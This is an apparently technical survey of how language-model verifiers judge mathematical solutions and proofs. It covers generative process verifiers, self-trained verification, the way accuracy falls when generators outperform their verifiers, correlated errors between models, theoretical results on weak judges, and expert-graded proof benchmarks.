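Heimdall was trained only on problems with a definite final answer, but Shi and Jin also tried it on ten olympiad proofs. Experts agreed with nine of its verdicts. It passed both correct proofs and rejected seven of the eight flawed ones, missing one that relied on an unstated assumption. Ten proofs are too few to estimate an error rate.

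Researchers still use much the same reward. *ReSI-Math* (2026), which includes problems with images, gives its judge a reward of 1 when the verdict matches a hidden label and 0 otherwise.

### How few labels and how small a model suffice

Heimdall needed many labelled solutions, but a model that already reasons well may need very few. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built process verifiers from reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They first tried prompting these models to check each step. Changing a few words of the prompt could shift the results by three or four points. Some checks repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, and in others the model solved the problem itself and never gave a verdict on the solution it was given.

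The team then had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write step-by-step checks. They kept 1,000 that were reasonably short and matched human annotators' labels at every step. Fine-tuning even the largest verifier on these checks took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. A verifier gets a high F1 score only if it both locates errors in flawed solutions and accepts correct ones. A 14-billion-parameter verifier trained on the 1,000 checks, which contained about 8,000 step labels, scored up to 8 points higher on this benchmark than a score-only verifier built from the same model and trained on 712,000 labels.

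Such a small training set was effective because the underlying models had already trained extensively on reasoning. The 1,000 examples mainly taught them to apply that reasoning to someone else's solution and finish with a usable verdict. The smallest model gained over 70 points, which suggests that it had rarely done this before. Verifiers trained on 65,000 checks were still clearly better at best-of-n than those trained on 1,000.

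The quality of the checks mattered more than their number. A verifier trained on 65,000 checks that were correct at every step was substantially better than one trained on 128,000 checks selected only for a correct final verdict.

The generative verifier also transferred better to other subjects. With a 32-billion-parameter generator answering graduate-level physics questions, the 14-billion-parameter verifier beat its score-only counterpart by 8 points in best-of-32. The test had only 86 questions, so the difference is about seven questions. Khalifa and colleagues also compared two ways to use more computation on a check. Sampling several checks and averaging them worked about as well as telling the verifier to go over its work again, and slightly better in some cases.

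They describe two weaknesses. The probability of "Yes" tends to be close to 0 or 1, so it is a poor measure of how confident the verifier should be. Once a verifier marks one step as wrong, it also becomes more likely to reject later steps.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, trained verifiers without human labels. They estimated whether each solution step was sound by sampling many continuations from it and measuring how often those continuations reached the right answer. They then had a reasoning model write checks of the steps, and discarded about half the data because the model's verdicts disagreed with the estimates. The final training set had 23,000 examples, but producing it required sampling up to 2,048 solutions per problem and up to 128 continuations per step. The verifiers also wrote short programs to test steps and read the output before giving a verdict.

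On ProcessBench, they scored as follows:

| Verifier | One check | Average of eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, 1.5 billion parameters | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM, 32 billion | 77.6 | 82.6 |

With eight checks, the smallest verifier scored higher than GPT-4o (61.9), and the 7-billion-parameter verifier scored higher than a score-only verifier with 72 billion parameters (78.3). All of them scored below o1-mini (87.9). ProcessBench uses a fixed collection of solutions, so these scores do not compare a verifier with one particular generator.

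Eight votes helped the 7-billion-parameter verifier more than moving to 32 billion parameters would have. If the checks are equally long, the eight votes take about 1.75 times as much computation as one check by the larger model. Voting helped most on the harder problems. On GSM8K, the smallest verifier's score fell slightly with voting, from 52.8 to 51.3.

Most of the benefit came from written reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data to answer only "Yes" or "No" scored 60.0. Training it to write and run code raised the score to 69.6 with eight votes, training it to reason in words raised it to 78.8, and doing both raised it to 80.5.

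### Learning from a copy that sees the answer

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, returned to the idea of a withheld reference solution. They use a single model in two roles. The teacher sees the problem, the candidate solution and a reference solution, while the student sees only the first two. The student writes a check, and training shifts the probabilities it gives to each token towards the teacher's:

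loss = D(student, teacher) + λ·L(verdict)

D measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and the second term rewards correct verdicts. The student trains on text it wrote itself, so it practices continuing from its own mistakes. GenRM trained only on text written by the better-informed model.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier in a loop. The generator writes a solution, the verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the generator revises, for up to 20 rounds. They used problems that the generator, Qwen3-8B, solved at least once in 32 attempts but less than 20% of the time. The loop ended with 20.6% of solutions correct with an untrained 8-billion-parameter verifier and 27.4% with a trained one. Trained verifiers with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, both smaller than the generator, reached 26.4% and 21.7%. The smallest trained verifier therefore did about as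 well as an untrained one nearly five times its size.

Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, Shi and Jin's approach, helped only slightly here, and adding a reward for critique quality had little effect. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Shi and Jin measured whether the verdict was right, while a generator revising its work also needs to know what to fix. To isolate the effect of the comments, Wu and Raghunathan gave the generator perfectly accurate verdicts. Comments from an untrained verifier then added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed incorrect, and comments from the trained verifier added another 3.2.

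Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's checks, which is close to GenRM's method, brought no gain in these experiments. GenRM's task was easier because it only required ranking finished solutions, mostly to simpler problems.

### Does learning to verify improve solving?

The GenRM experiments already suggested that solving problems and checking solutions are skills that support each other. When the team added written checks to a generator's training data, its coverage rose, more on simple word puzzles than on GSM8K. But the generator was also trained on correct solutions.

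In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of each model only to solve problems and another only to judge its own solutions, using reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. They measured solving on six mathematics benchmarks, and verification on solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a better solver than any of the models tested.

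| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to verify | Verifying, before training | Verifying, after training to solve | Verifying, after training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to verify solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and their solutions were shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recognise when its reasoning was going wrong, and so did less needless rechecking. In a follow-up test, they planted mistakes in partly finished solutions, and the verification-trained model recovered from them more often.

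They also conclude that learning to solve does not bring a matching improvement in verification. This holds for the two smaller models, but training the 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems improved its verification by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training it to verify. The asymmetry may shrink as models grow, although three sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

The models trained to solve may also have been a weak comparison, since matching them means less on benchmarks where that training achieved little. On 500 MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% after training to solve and 74.7% after training to verify. Zhao and colleagues measured the same model at 76.2% on MATH problems with no extra training. Different prompts and settings could explain the lower scores, and on AIME 2024 both trained versions scored well above the 7.1% that Zhao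 and colleagues measured.

When Chen and colleagues alternated between the two kinds of training, average accuracy was 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three sizes, higher in each case than with training only to solve.

Duo and colleagues found a larger benefit in a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained one copy for 250 steps on solving problems, and another for 145 steps on judging solutions and then 105 steps on solving problems. The second copy averaged 79.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 76.1% for the first, and its solutions were 42% shorter. The largest difference was on HMMT, a hard competition set, where the second copy scored 70.0% and the first scored 60.8%.

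On AIME 2024, the copy of this model trained only to judge solutions used about 22,400 tokens per problem, slightly more than the copy trained only to solve problems. Solutions became shorter only after the second stage, so Chen and colleagues' finding that verification training alone shortens solutions may not apply to larger models.

A generator can also learn from a verifier's comments. Wu and Raghunathan continued training a generator inside the revision loop after it had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer was right. On problems the original model rarely solved, its accuracy on first attempts, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Further ordinary training gave no improvement. Across these problems and a harder set, most of the gain did not require a trained verifier. First-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when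 the generator commented on its own work, and to 31.2% with comments from the trained verifier.

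## How accuracy changes when the generator is the better solver

A verifier that works well on one generator's solutions may do much worse on another's, because better solvers make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters check one another's work. Each model acted as both generator and verifier, so the better solver in a pairing was sometimes the generator and sometimes the verifier.

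The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 that test knowledge and 901 that test reasoning in ordinary language. The team defined a problem's difficulty by its average pass rate across generators, with 64 attempts each, so a problem that most generators usually solve counts as easy.

The verifiers worked from a prompt and had no special training for the task. A trained verifier of the same size might do better.

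### Hard problems and strong generators cause different errors

The true positive rate (TPR) depended mainly on the problem. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, TPR rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, while the true negative rate (TNR) showed no clear trend.

As generators became better solvers, TNR fell sharply, while TPR, already mostly above 0.7, rose slightly. For example, the Qwen2.5-72B verifier's TNR dropped from 0.68 to 0.17, as described earlier.

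A strong generator fails mostly on hard problems, so its wrong solutions might be harder to judge for that reason alone. To rule this out, the team compared TNR only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution per generator for each problem.

This filter may keep problems whose reference answers are wrong, because nearly every generator will appear to fail them. A strong generator's solution to such a problem may well be right but marked wrong, and a verifier that accepts it loses TNR unfairly. These problems could exaggerate the fall from 0.68 to 0.17, but they would have to make up a large part of the comparison to explain it.

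TPR is low on hard problems partly because verifiers solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up the same with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice moved. GPT-4o, acting as verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own answer.

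A verifier that works this way can do worse than guessing when there are few possible answers. Suppose a question has three options, A is right, and the verifier wrongly picks B. It rejects every solution that answers A, so its TPR is 0. It accepts B and rejects C, so its TNR is 0.5 if wrong solutions are split evenly between B and C. Its balanced accuracy is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which have only three options.

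### Why a better solver's mistakes are harder to catch

Weak generators often make errors that are easy to spot, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong or stopping without giving an answer. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for such errors in nearly 99,000 wrong solutions, and found that these errors became less common as generators improved. Strong generators tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

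In one problem from the study, Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, which gives 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but included the odd-sum case in its total and gave a probability of 1. The Qwen2.5-72B verifier identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the solution.

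On the same problem, GPT-4o claimed that both numbers must be odd. It overlooked the case where both are 2, made no other mistakes, and arrived at 25/36. Although the same verifier had just shown that it could solve the problem, it followed GPT-4o's reasoning, accepted the solution, and repeated the false claim in its explanation.

Being able to solve a problem usually helps a verifier catch wrong solutions to it, but it is not enough. Across all problems, a verifier's balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its own pass rate. The relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy rose at first and then levelled off at about 0.65. On the easiest ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1.

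The team also tested two models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode. Unlike the ordinary models, these were better at spotting errors on easier problems than on harder ones. Their TNR still declined as generators improved, though apparently less steeply. The main patterns also held for a verifier with 235 billion parameters and for two other prompts, including one with an instruction to solve the problem first.

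### From error rates to final accuracy

The precision formula shows how much a falling TNR matters. The two cases below use the two TNRs measured for Qwen2.5-72B, and both assume a verifier TPR of 0.9. The generator accuracies are made up.

| Generator accuracy | TNR | Accuracy of accepted solutions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.68 | 65% | 25 points |
| 70% | 0.17 | 72% | 2 points |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 0.9/0.32, or about 2.8, in the first case, but only by 0.9/0.83, or about 1.08, in the second. In the second case, the user therefore learns almost nothing from a verdict of "correct". The better generator still gives the better final result, but its lead shrinks from 30 points to about 6.5.

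Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect in real models. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points. Across whole benchmarks, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. A good verifier may therefore let someone use a cheaper generator, but it does little for someone who already has the best one.

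A better verifier does not always help much more than a weaker one. In a comparison of GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers, GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard problems and with strong generators. In these cases neither verifier helped much, with gains of about ten points at most.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. A strong verifier might have a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.6, and a weak one 0.9 and 0.4. If the generator is right half the time, accuracy among the solutions they accept rises to 70% and 60%. If it is right 95% of the time, accuracy rises to 97.8% and 96.6%, because there was little left to gain. If it is right 5% of the time, accuracy rises to only 11% and 7%, because most of the solutions they accept are still wrong.

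The two verifiers' error rates also move closer together. On very hard problems, even the better verifier often can't work out the answer, and both verifiers miss most of the errors in strong generators' solutions. A small verifier may therefore match a large one on these solutions because both are failing.

### Shared mistakes

A verifier is also likely to miss an error that it would have made itself. Lu and colleagues compared how verifiers judged their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family (such as Llama 3 or Qwen2.5), and solutions from other families. Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged those from other families. Better solvers accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

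The team also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using a program that converts each text into numbers representing its meaning. The more similar the generator's and verifier's solutions were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong ones. This held both for models from the same family and for models from different families. The pattern may partly reflect the models' skill, because two strong models may write similar solutions and also make errors that are hard to spot.

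Training models to reason at length made them less useful for verifying their own solutions but more useful for verifying those from other model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. The researchers searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a Qwen3 solution still contains a mistake, the model has probably already missed it in one check, so a second check is less likely to find it.

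Choosing a verifier from another company reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

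Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, where the data allowed the comparison, between models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this agreement, since two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong when the key is wrong.

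A verifier that solves the problem and compares answers accepts a wrong solution whenever it reaches the same wrong answer. Suppose it fails on 70% of the problems that the generator gets wrong. If the two give the same answer on 60% of the problems they both get wrong, the verifier accepts 42% of the wrong solutions. If they give the same answer on 33%, it accepts 23%.

Kim and colleagues tested an extreme case, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overestimated models less accurate than itself and underestimated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever it had failed the question. In contrast, Zhou and colleagues' verifiers nearly always accepted correct solutions from strong generators, probably because they could read the reasoning. Reading the reasoning can lead a verifier to accept a correct answer it would not have found, but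 it can also lead it to accept a wrong answer with a plausible explanation.

Shared errors also limit what a panel of verifiers can achieve. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, and estimated that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same result. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ:

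effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so even a very large panel with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent judges.

### Trained verifiers, newer generators and harder problems

Training may fix some of these weaknesses, but a trained verifier learns from particular generators and problems. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the generators change. The judges received two solutions from the same generator, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. This is easier than judging a single solution, because exactly one of the two is guaranteed to be correct.

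The team divided nine generators into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges. The first two were also in the weak group, so the strong generators were clearly better solvers than they were.

Every judge trained on weak generators' solutions was less accurate on strong generators' solutions. Some of this drop may occur because the questions are harder. A question can only produce a pair of correct and incorrect solutions if the generator sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong, and strong generators tend to do that on harder questions.

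Retraining on strong generators' solutions improved the judges' accuracy in every case, by up to 7.6 points. The old and retrained judges were compared on the same test pairs, so harder test questions cannot explain the gain. The retrained judges also did about as well as the old ones on weak generators' solutions. For two of the three models, continuing to train an old judge on new solutions worked nearly as well as starting again.

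Singh and colleagues also found that nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, even when the generators stayed the same. This matters because people can reliably label solutions to easy problems but most need help with hard ones.

Earlier work on generalising from easy to hard problems was more encouraging. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) proposed training verifiers only on easy problems and using them to score solutions to hard ones, which needed no labels. *Generative Verifiers* describes verifiers from that line of work as generalising from easier to harder MATH problems, and its own verifiers generalised further, from grade-school to competition problems.

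*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) looked at the general question, with models that answer questions instead of verifying solutions. It measures how much of the benefit of training on hard data a model gets from easy data:

share recovered = (accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

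If a model scored 50% without training, 70% after training on hard data, and 66% after training on easy data, the easy data would have produced 80% of the gain from the hard data. The measured shares were between 70% and 100%, though there were signs of a decline when the gap in difficulty became large. The models may also have seen some of the hard questions before, which would make the transfer look better than it was.

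These studies change the problems but don't show what happens when the generator improves too. The generator in *Generative Verifiers* got most of the MATH problems wrong, and many of its errors were probably obvious. A verifier trained on easy problems might do much worse on the rare, subtle errors of a model that solves nearly all the MATH problems.

### What theory says about weaker solvers as judges

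A poor solver can in principle be an excellent judge. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* for the type of verifier used in V-STaR, whose score is β·log[V(y|x) / G(y|x)], with V the verifier and G the reference model. Such a verifier doesn't have to become a good solver, even though raising a correct solution's score means making the verifier more likely to write it.

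The theorem says that V can score every correct solution at least δ higher than every incorrect one, even if its own chance of solving the problem satisfies

V(correct | x) ≤ G(correct | x)·exp(δ/β)

Suppose we multiply the reference model's probability of every correct solution by 10, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct solution now scores β·log 10 higher than every incorrect one, so the new model is a perfect verifier. But if the reference model solved the problem once in a million attempts, the new model solves it at most ten times in a million.

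The team also tested this with a one-billion-parameter model on graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can be very hard, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows a line and that no point is missed or repeated. The trained verifier ranked valid cycles above invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new graphs, but it wrote no valid cycles itself.

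The theorem shows only that such a verifier exists. It leaves open whether training would find it, how much data that would take, and whether a small model could represent it for difficult mathematics. The graph task also has a short, mechanical check, unlike a long argument in words. In the same paper, Razin and colleagues found that verifiers of this type rely heavily on the exact wording of a solution and often do worse on paraphrased or translated solutions. A new generator with a different style could cause a similar drop in accuracy.

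In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) studied how a verifier can learn while the generator keeps changing. In their model, a verifier reads a solution step by step and names the first faulty step, if there is one. An expert then reveals the right verdict, and the verifier updates. The next solution can be anything, including one written in response to the verifier's earlier decisions. The main assumption is that the learner starts with a set of candidate verifiers, one of which always agrees with the expert.

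A simple strategy is to follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates drop out. With a million candidates, the learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, however the generator behaves.

The learner may make some of those mistakes by accepting faulty steps. If it must never accept one, it has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate verifier would reject it. It could then wrongly reject as many as 999,999 correct steps before finding the right verifier. If it is allowed to accept just one faulty step, the worst case falls to about 1,400 mistakes in total.

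Balcan and colleagues then used such a verifier to improve a weak generator. A generator with a 50% chance of writing each next step correctly will get a whole 20-step solution right about once in a million attempts. If a good verifier checks each step and the generator retries after every rejection, the pair can usually finish the solution. When it can't, it outputs "I don't know". The chance of a wrong solution depends on how often the verifier accepts faulty steps.

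They also proved that a verifier trained only on conversations between the generator and a perfect verifier can accept many more faulty steps than one trained on its own conversations with the generator. This is because an imperfect verifier sometimes rejects a correct step, and the generator may respond with something that never appeared in the training data. The result fits with the benefit that Singh and colleagues saw from retraining, although the verifier gave the generator no feedback in their setting.

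The guarantees cover stronger generators only under demanding conditions. The candidate verifiers must include a perfect one, which is doubtful when a small model judges a much better solver. The mistake limit holds for any sequence of solutions, but only while an expert keeps correcting the verifier, which nobody can do if the generator's work is beyond the experts. A complete collection of correct solutions can sometimes replace the expert, but new and difficult problems don't come with one. The limit on wrong final solutions applies to the generator used in training, so it may not hold for a better one.

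### Weaker verifiers on difficult proofs and computer tasks

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) strengthens the case for small verifiers. It reports that smaller models were within about 10% of the best models in balanced accuracy, though their verdicts varied more across repeated runs. Their main problem seemed to be the prompts. With a set of prompts aimed at their typical failures, models such as Qwen3.5-35B performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, without additional training.

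However, a small gap in balanced accuracy can hide a large difference in false positives. If two verifiers both have a TPR of 0.95 but have TNRs of 0.75 and 0.55, their balanced accuracies are 0.85 and 0.75, but the first accepts 25% of the wrong proofs and the second accepts 45%. A verifier that matches a frontier model is also only as useful as that model's verdicts, as the comparison between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B showed.

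Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*: how many invalid solutions a verifier can reject while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. Their main verifier was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that they chose because it was relatively weak for the task. It checked proofs from three benchmarks. One consisted of problems from the Putnam university competition, for which frontier models had written the invalid solutions, and another was at research level.

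Their method, OSVerify, has two stages. The model first searches the whole solution and its parts for possible errors. It then judges separately whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. On the research-level problems, the model was much better at judging a specific suspected error than a whole solution. The team also trained a version of the second stage with reinforcement learning.

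| Share of invalid solutions rejected | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval (research level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 16 checks of the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify, no training | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, trained second stage | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Adding more votes on whole solutions stopped helping after a while, so the improvement came from dividing the task, not just from using more computation. Training helped a lot on the Putnam problems, much less on the research problems (which were not in the training data), and not at all on Hard2Verify.

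The Putnam result may be too favourable. People wrote the valid solutions, which were the official ones, while language models wrote the invalid ones, and the training data also included Putnam solutions. A trained verifier could have learned to accept solutions written in the official style. The team also chose the rejection thresholds using the test solutions, which makes all the figures in the table somewhat optimistic. Even so, the verifier rejected more than half of the invalid research-level solutions and few of the valid ones, which is far better than one might expect from the TNR of 0.17 in Zhou and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and problems, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the method.

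Results on computer tasks are less encouraging. *Blind Spots* (2026) tests verifiers on tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands. The generator, Qwen3.5-9B, made 32 attempts at each task, and each verifier picked the attempt it rated most likely to have succeeded. On the easier of two benchmarks, a random attempt succeeded 42.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B raised this to 54.2% by judging its own attempts, and GLM-5.2, a frontier model, raised it to 64.6%.

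These gains closed 28% and 53% of the selection gap, which implies that at least one attempt succeeded on about 85% of the tasks. The test shows that a small model can produce many successful attempts that it then fails to recognise, and that a much stronger verifier still misses nearly half of the available improvement. Because the generator was small, the test doesn't show how either verifier would handle a frontier model's mistakes.

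## Verifiers for written proofs

An answer matcher is of little use for grading proofs. Most proof problems state the conclusion in advance, so nearly every attempt ends with the right statement, and the grader has to decide whether the argument supports it.

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's attempt to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves that enclose a given area. The model shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, and concludes that the circle is the shortest. The conclusion is true, but the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because every other number n is smaller than n² and so can't be the largest. Four steps earlier, the proof also mixes up a sign convention. That error is easy to fix, but a grader who stopped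 there would miss the more serious gap about existence.

### Expert labels are slow and noisy

Labeling proofs takes time and mathematical training. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that undergraduates needed about 90 hours to grade 864 competition proofs. Two people graded each proof, and a third settled disagreements.

Expert graders also disagree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and had two experts each give 48 of these solutions a mark out of 7. The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. None of the 20 language models in the study agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

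Some expert labels are wrong. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined olympiad proofs that human graders had given full marks but a model had rejected. In 20 such cases, GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine and a minor error in nine, and its objection made no sense in the other two. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections made no sense. A strong verifier's TPR may therefore be higher than benchmarks suggest.

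### AI judges compared with human graders

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges of university-level proofs. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. The seven judges had a rubric for each problem, which most verifiers don't get.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 had the closest pass rate, at 72.2%, but it accepted 39.6% of the proofs the experts failed and rejected 12.3% of those they passed. These errors largely cancelled out in its pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the team considered the strongest judge, accepted 38.0% of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%. These rates imply that about one in six of the proofs GPT-5.2 Pro accepted was flawed.

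The judges' errors varied by subject. Some were much too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object with particular properties. Several were too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept routine steps without a full derivation. A stricter rubric barely changed how well GPT-5.2 Pro's marks matched the experts' (a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.69).

Kong and colleagues tested newer models on 888 proofs written by language models and graded by experts with PhD-level training. They selected proofs on which a verifier's repeated verdicts had disagreed, so a random sample of model-written proofs would probably be easier to judge. Their main measure is balanced F1, which is low if either TPR or TNR is low:

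balanced F1 = 2·TPR·TNR / (TPR + TNR)

The table also shows how many undergraduate problems each model could prove itself. "Xhigh" is a setting that makes GPT-5.5 reason for longer.

| Model | Problems proved | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | TNR, with credit for the right error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8% |
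| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 30.7% |

The last three models accepted most of the wrong proofs. This may be partly because a proof is labeled wrong even if its worst error is small and fixable.

For the last column, another model compared each critique with the experts' notes. A rejection earned full credit if its critique identified all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it identified the fatal error but missed smaller ones, and 0.5 if it matched the experts' objections poorly. Dividing this column by the TNR gives the average credit per rejection, which was 0.75 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude caught far fewer wrong proofs, but it usually identified the real problem in those it rejected.

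### Good provers catch more errors but also reject more valid proofs

Kong and colleagues also compared 11 models as provers and as verifiers on the same 31 problems from doctoral-level sources. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the models identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Proving skill had a correlation of 0.784 with the version of TNR that gives credit for the right error, but only 0.214 with balanced F1.

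The two differ because better provers tended to accept fewer valid proofs. The correlation between proving skill and TPR was −0.492, although 11 models are too few to be confident about a correlation of that size. GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best prover, accepted 53% of the valid proofs of these problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 99%. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap.

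This complicates Zhou and colleagues' finding that better solvers are better verifiers. Mathematical skill seems to help a model find errors in proofs, but the model also has to judge how much detail a proof needs. The proving scores came from a verifier that Kong and colleagues had trained, so they may favour models whose proofs suit that verifier.

### A verifier can learn style instead of mathematics

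A verifier can score well on a proof benchmark without following the arguments. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a keyword rule in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. The rule labels a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it labels the proof correct if the text contains three hyphens in a row, and incorrect if not.

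The rule correctly judged 65% of the proofs in a test set of 292, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1 and an estimated 90% for human graders. It worked because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, tend to separate sections with hyphens. A small classifier trained on numerical representations of the texts was correct 75% of the time.

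The team, mostly based at NVIDIA, therefore added a test where such cues don't help. They took 19 hard problems with final answers and collected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each. Solutions with wrong answers can't be valid proofs, so a verifier that checks the mathematics should accept few of them. The generators were GPT-OSS-120B and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, both larger than the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 verifier.

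They trained the verifier by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 human-graded proofs, with a reward that depended only on the verdict. The results below use a majority vote over five verdicts:

| Verifier | Precision on proofs | TPR on proofs | Precision on final answers | TPR on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
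| Untrained, with a stricter prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

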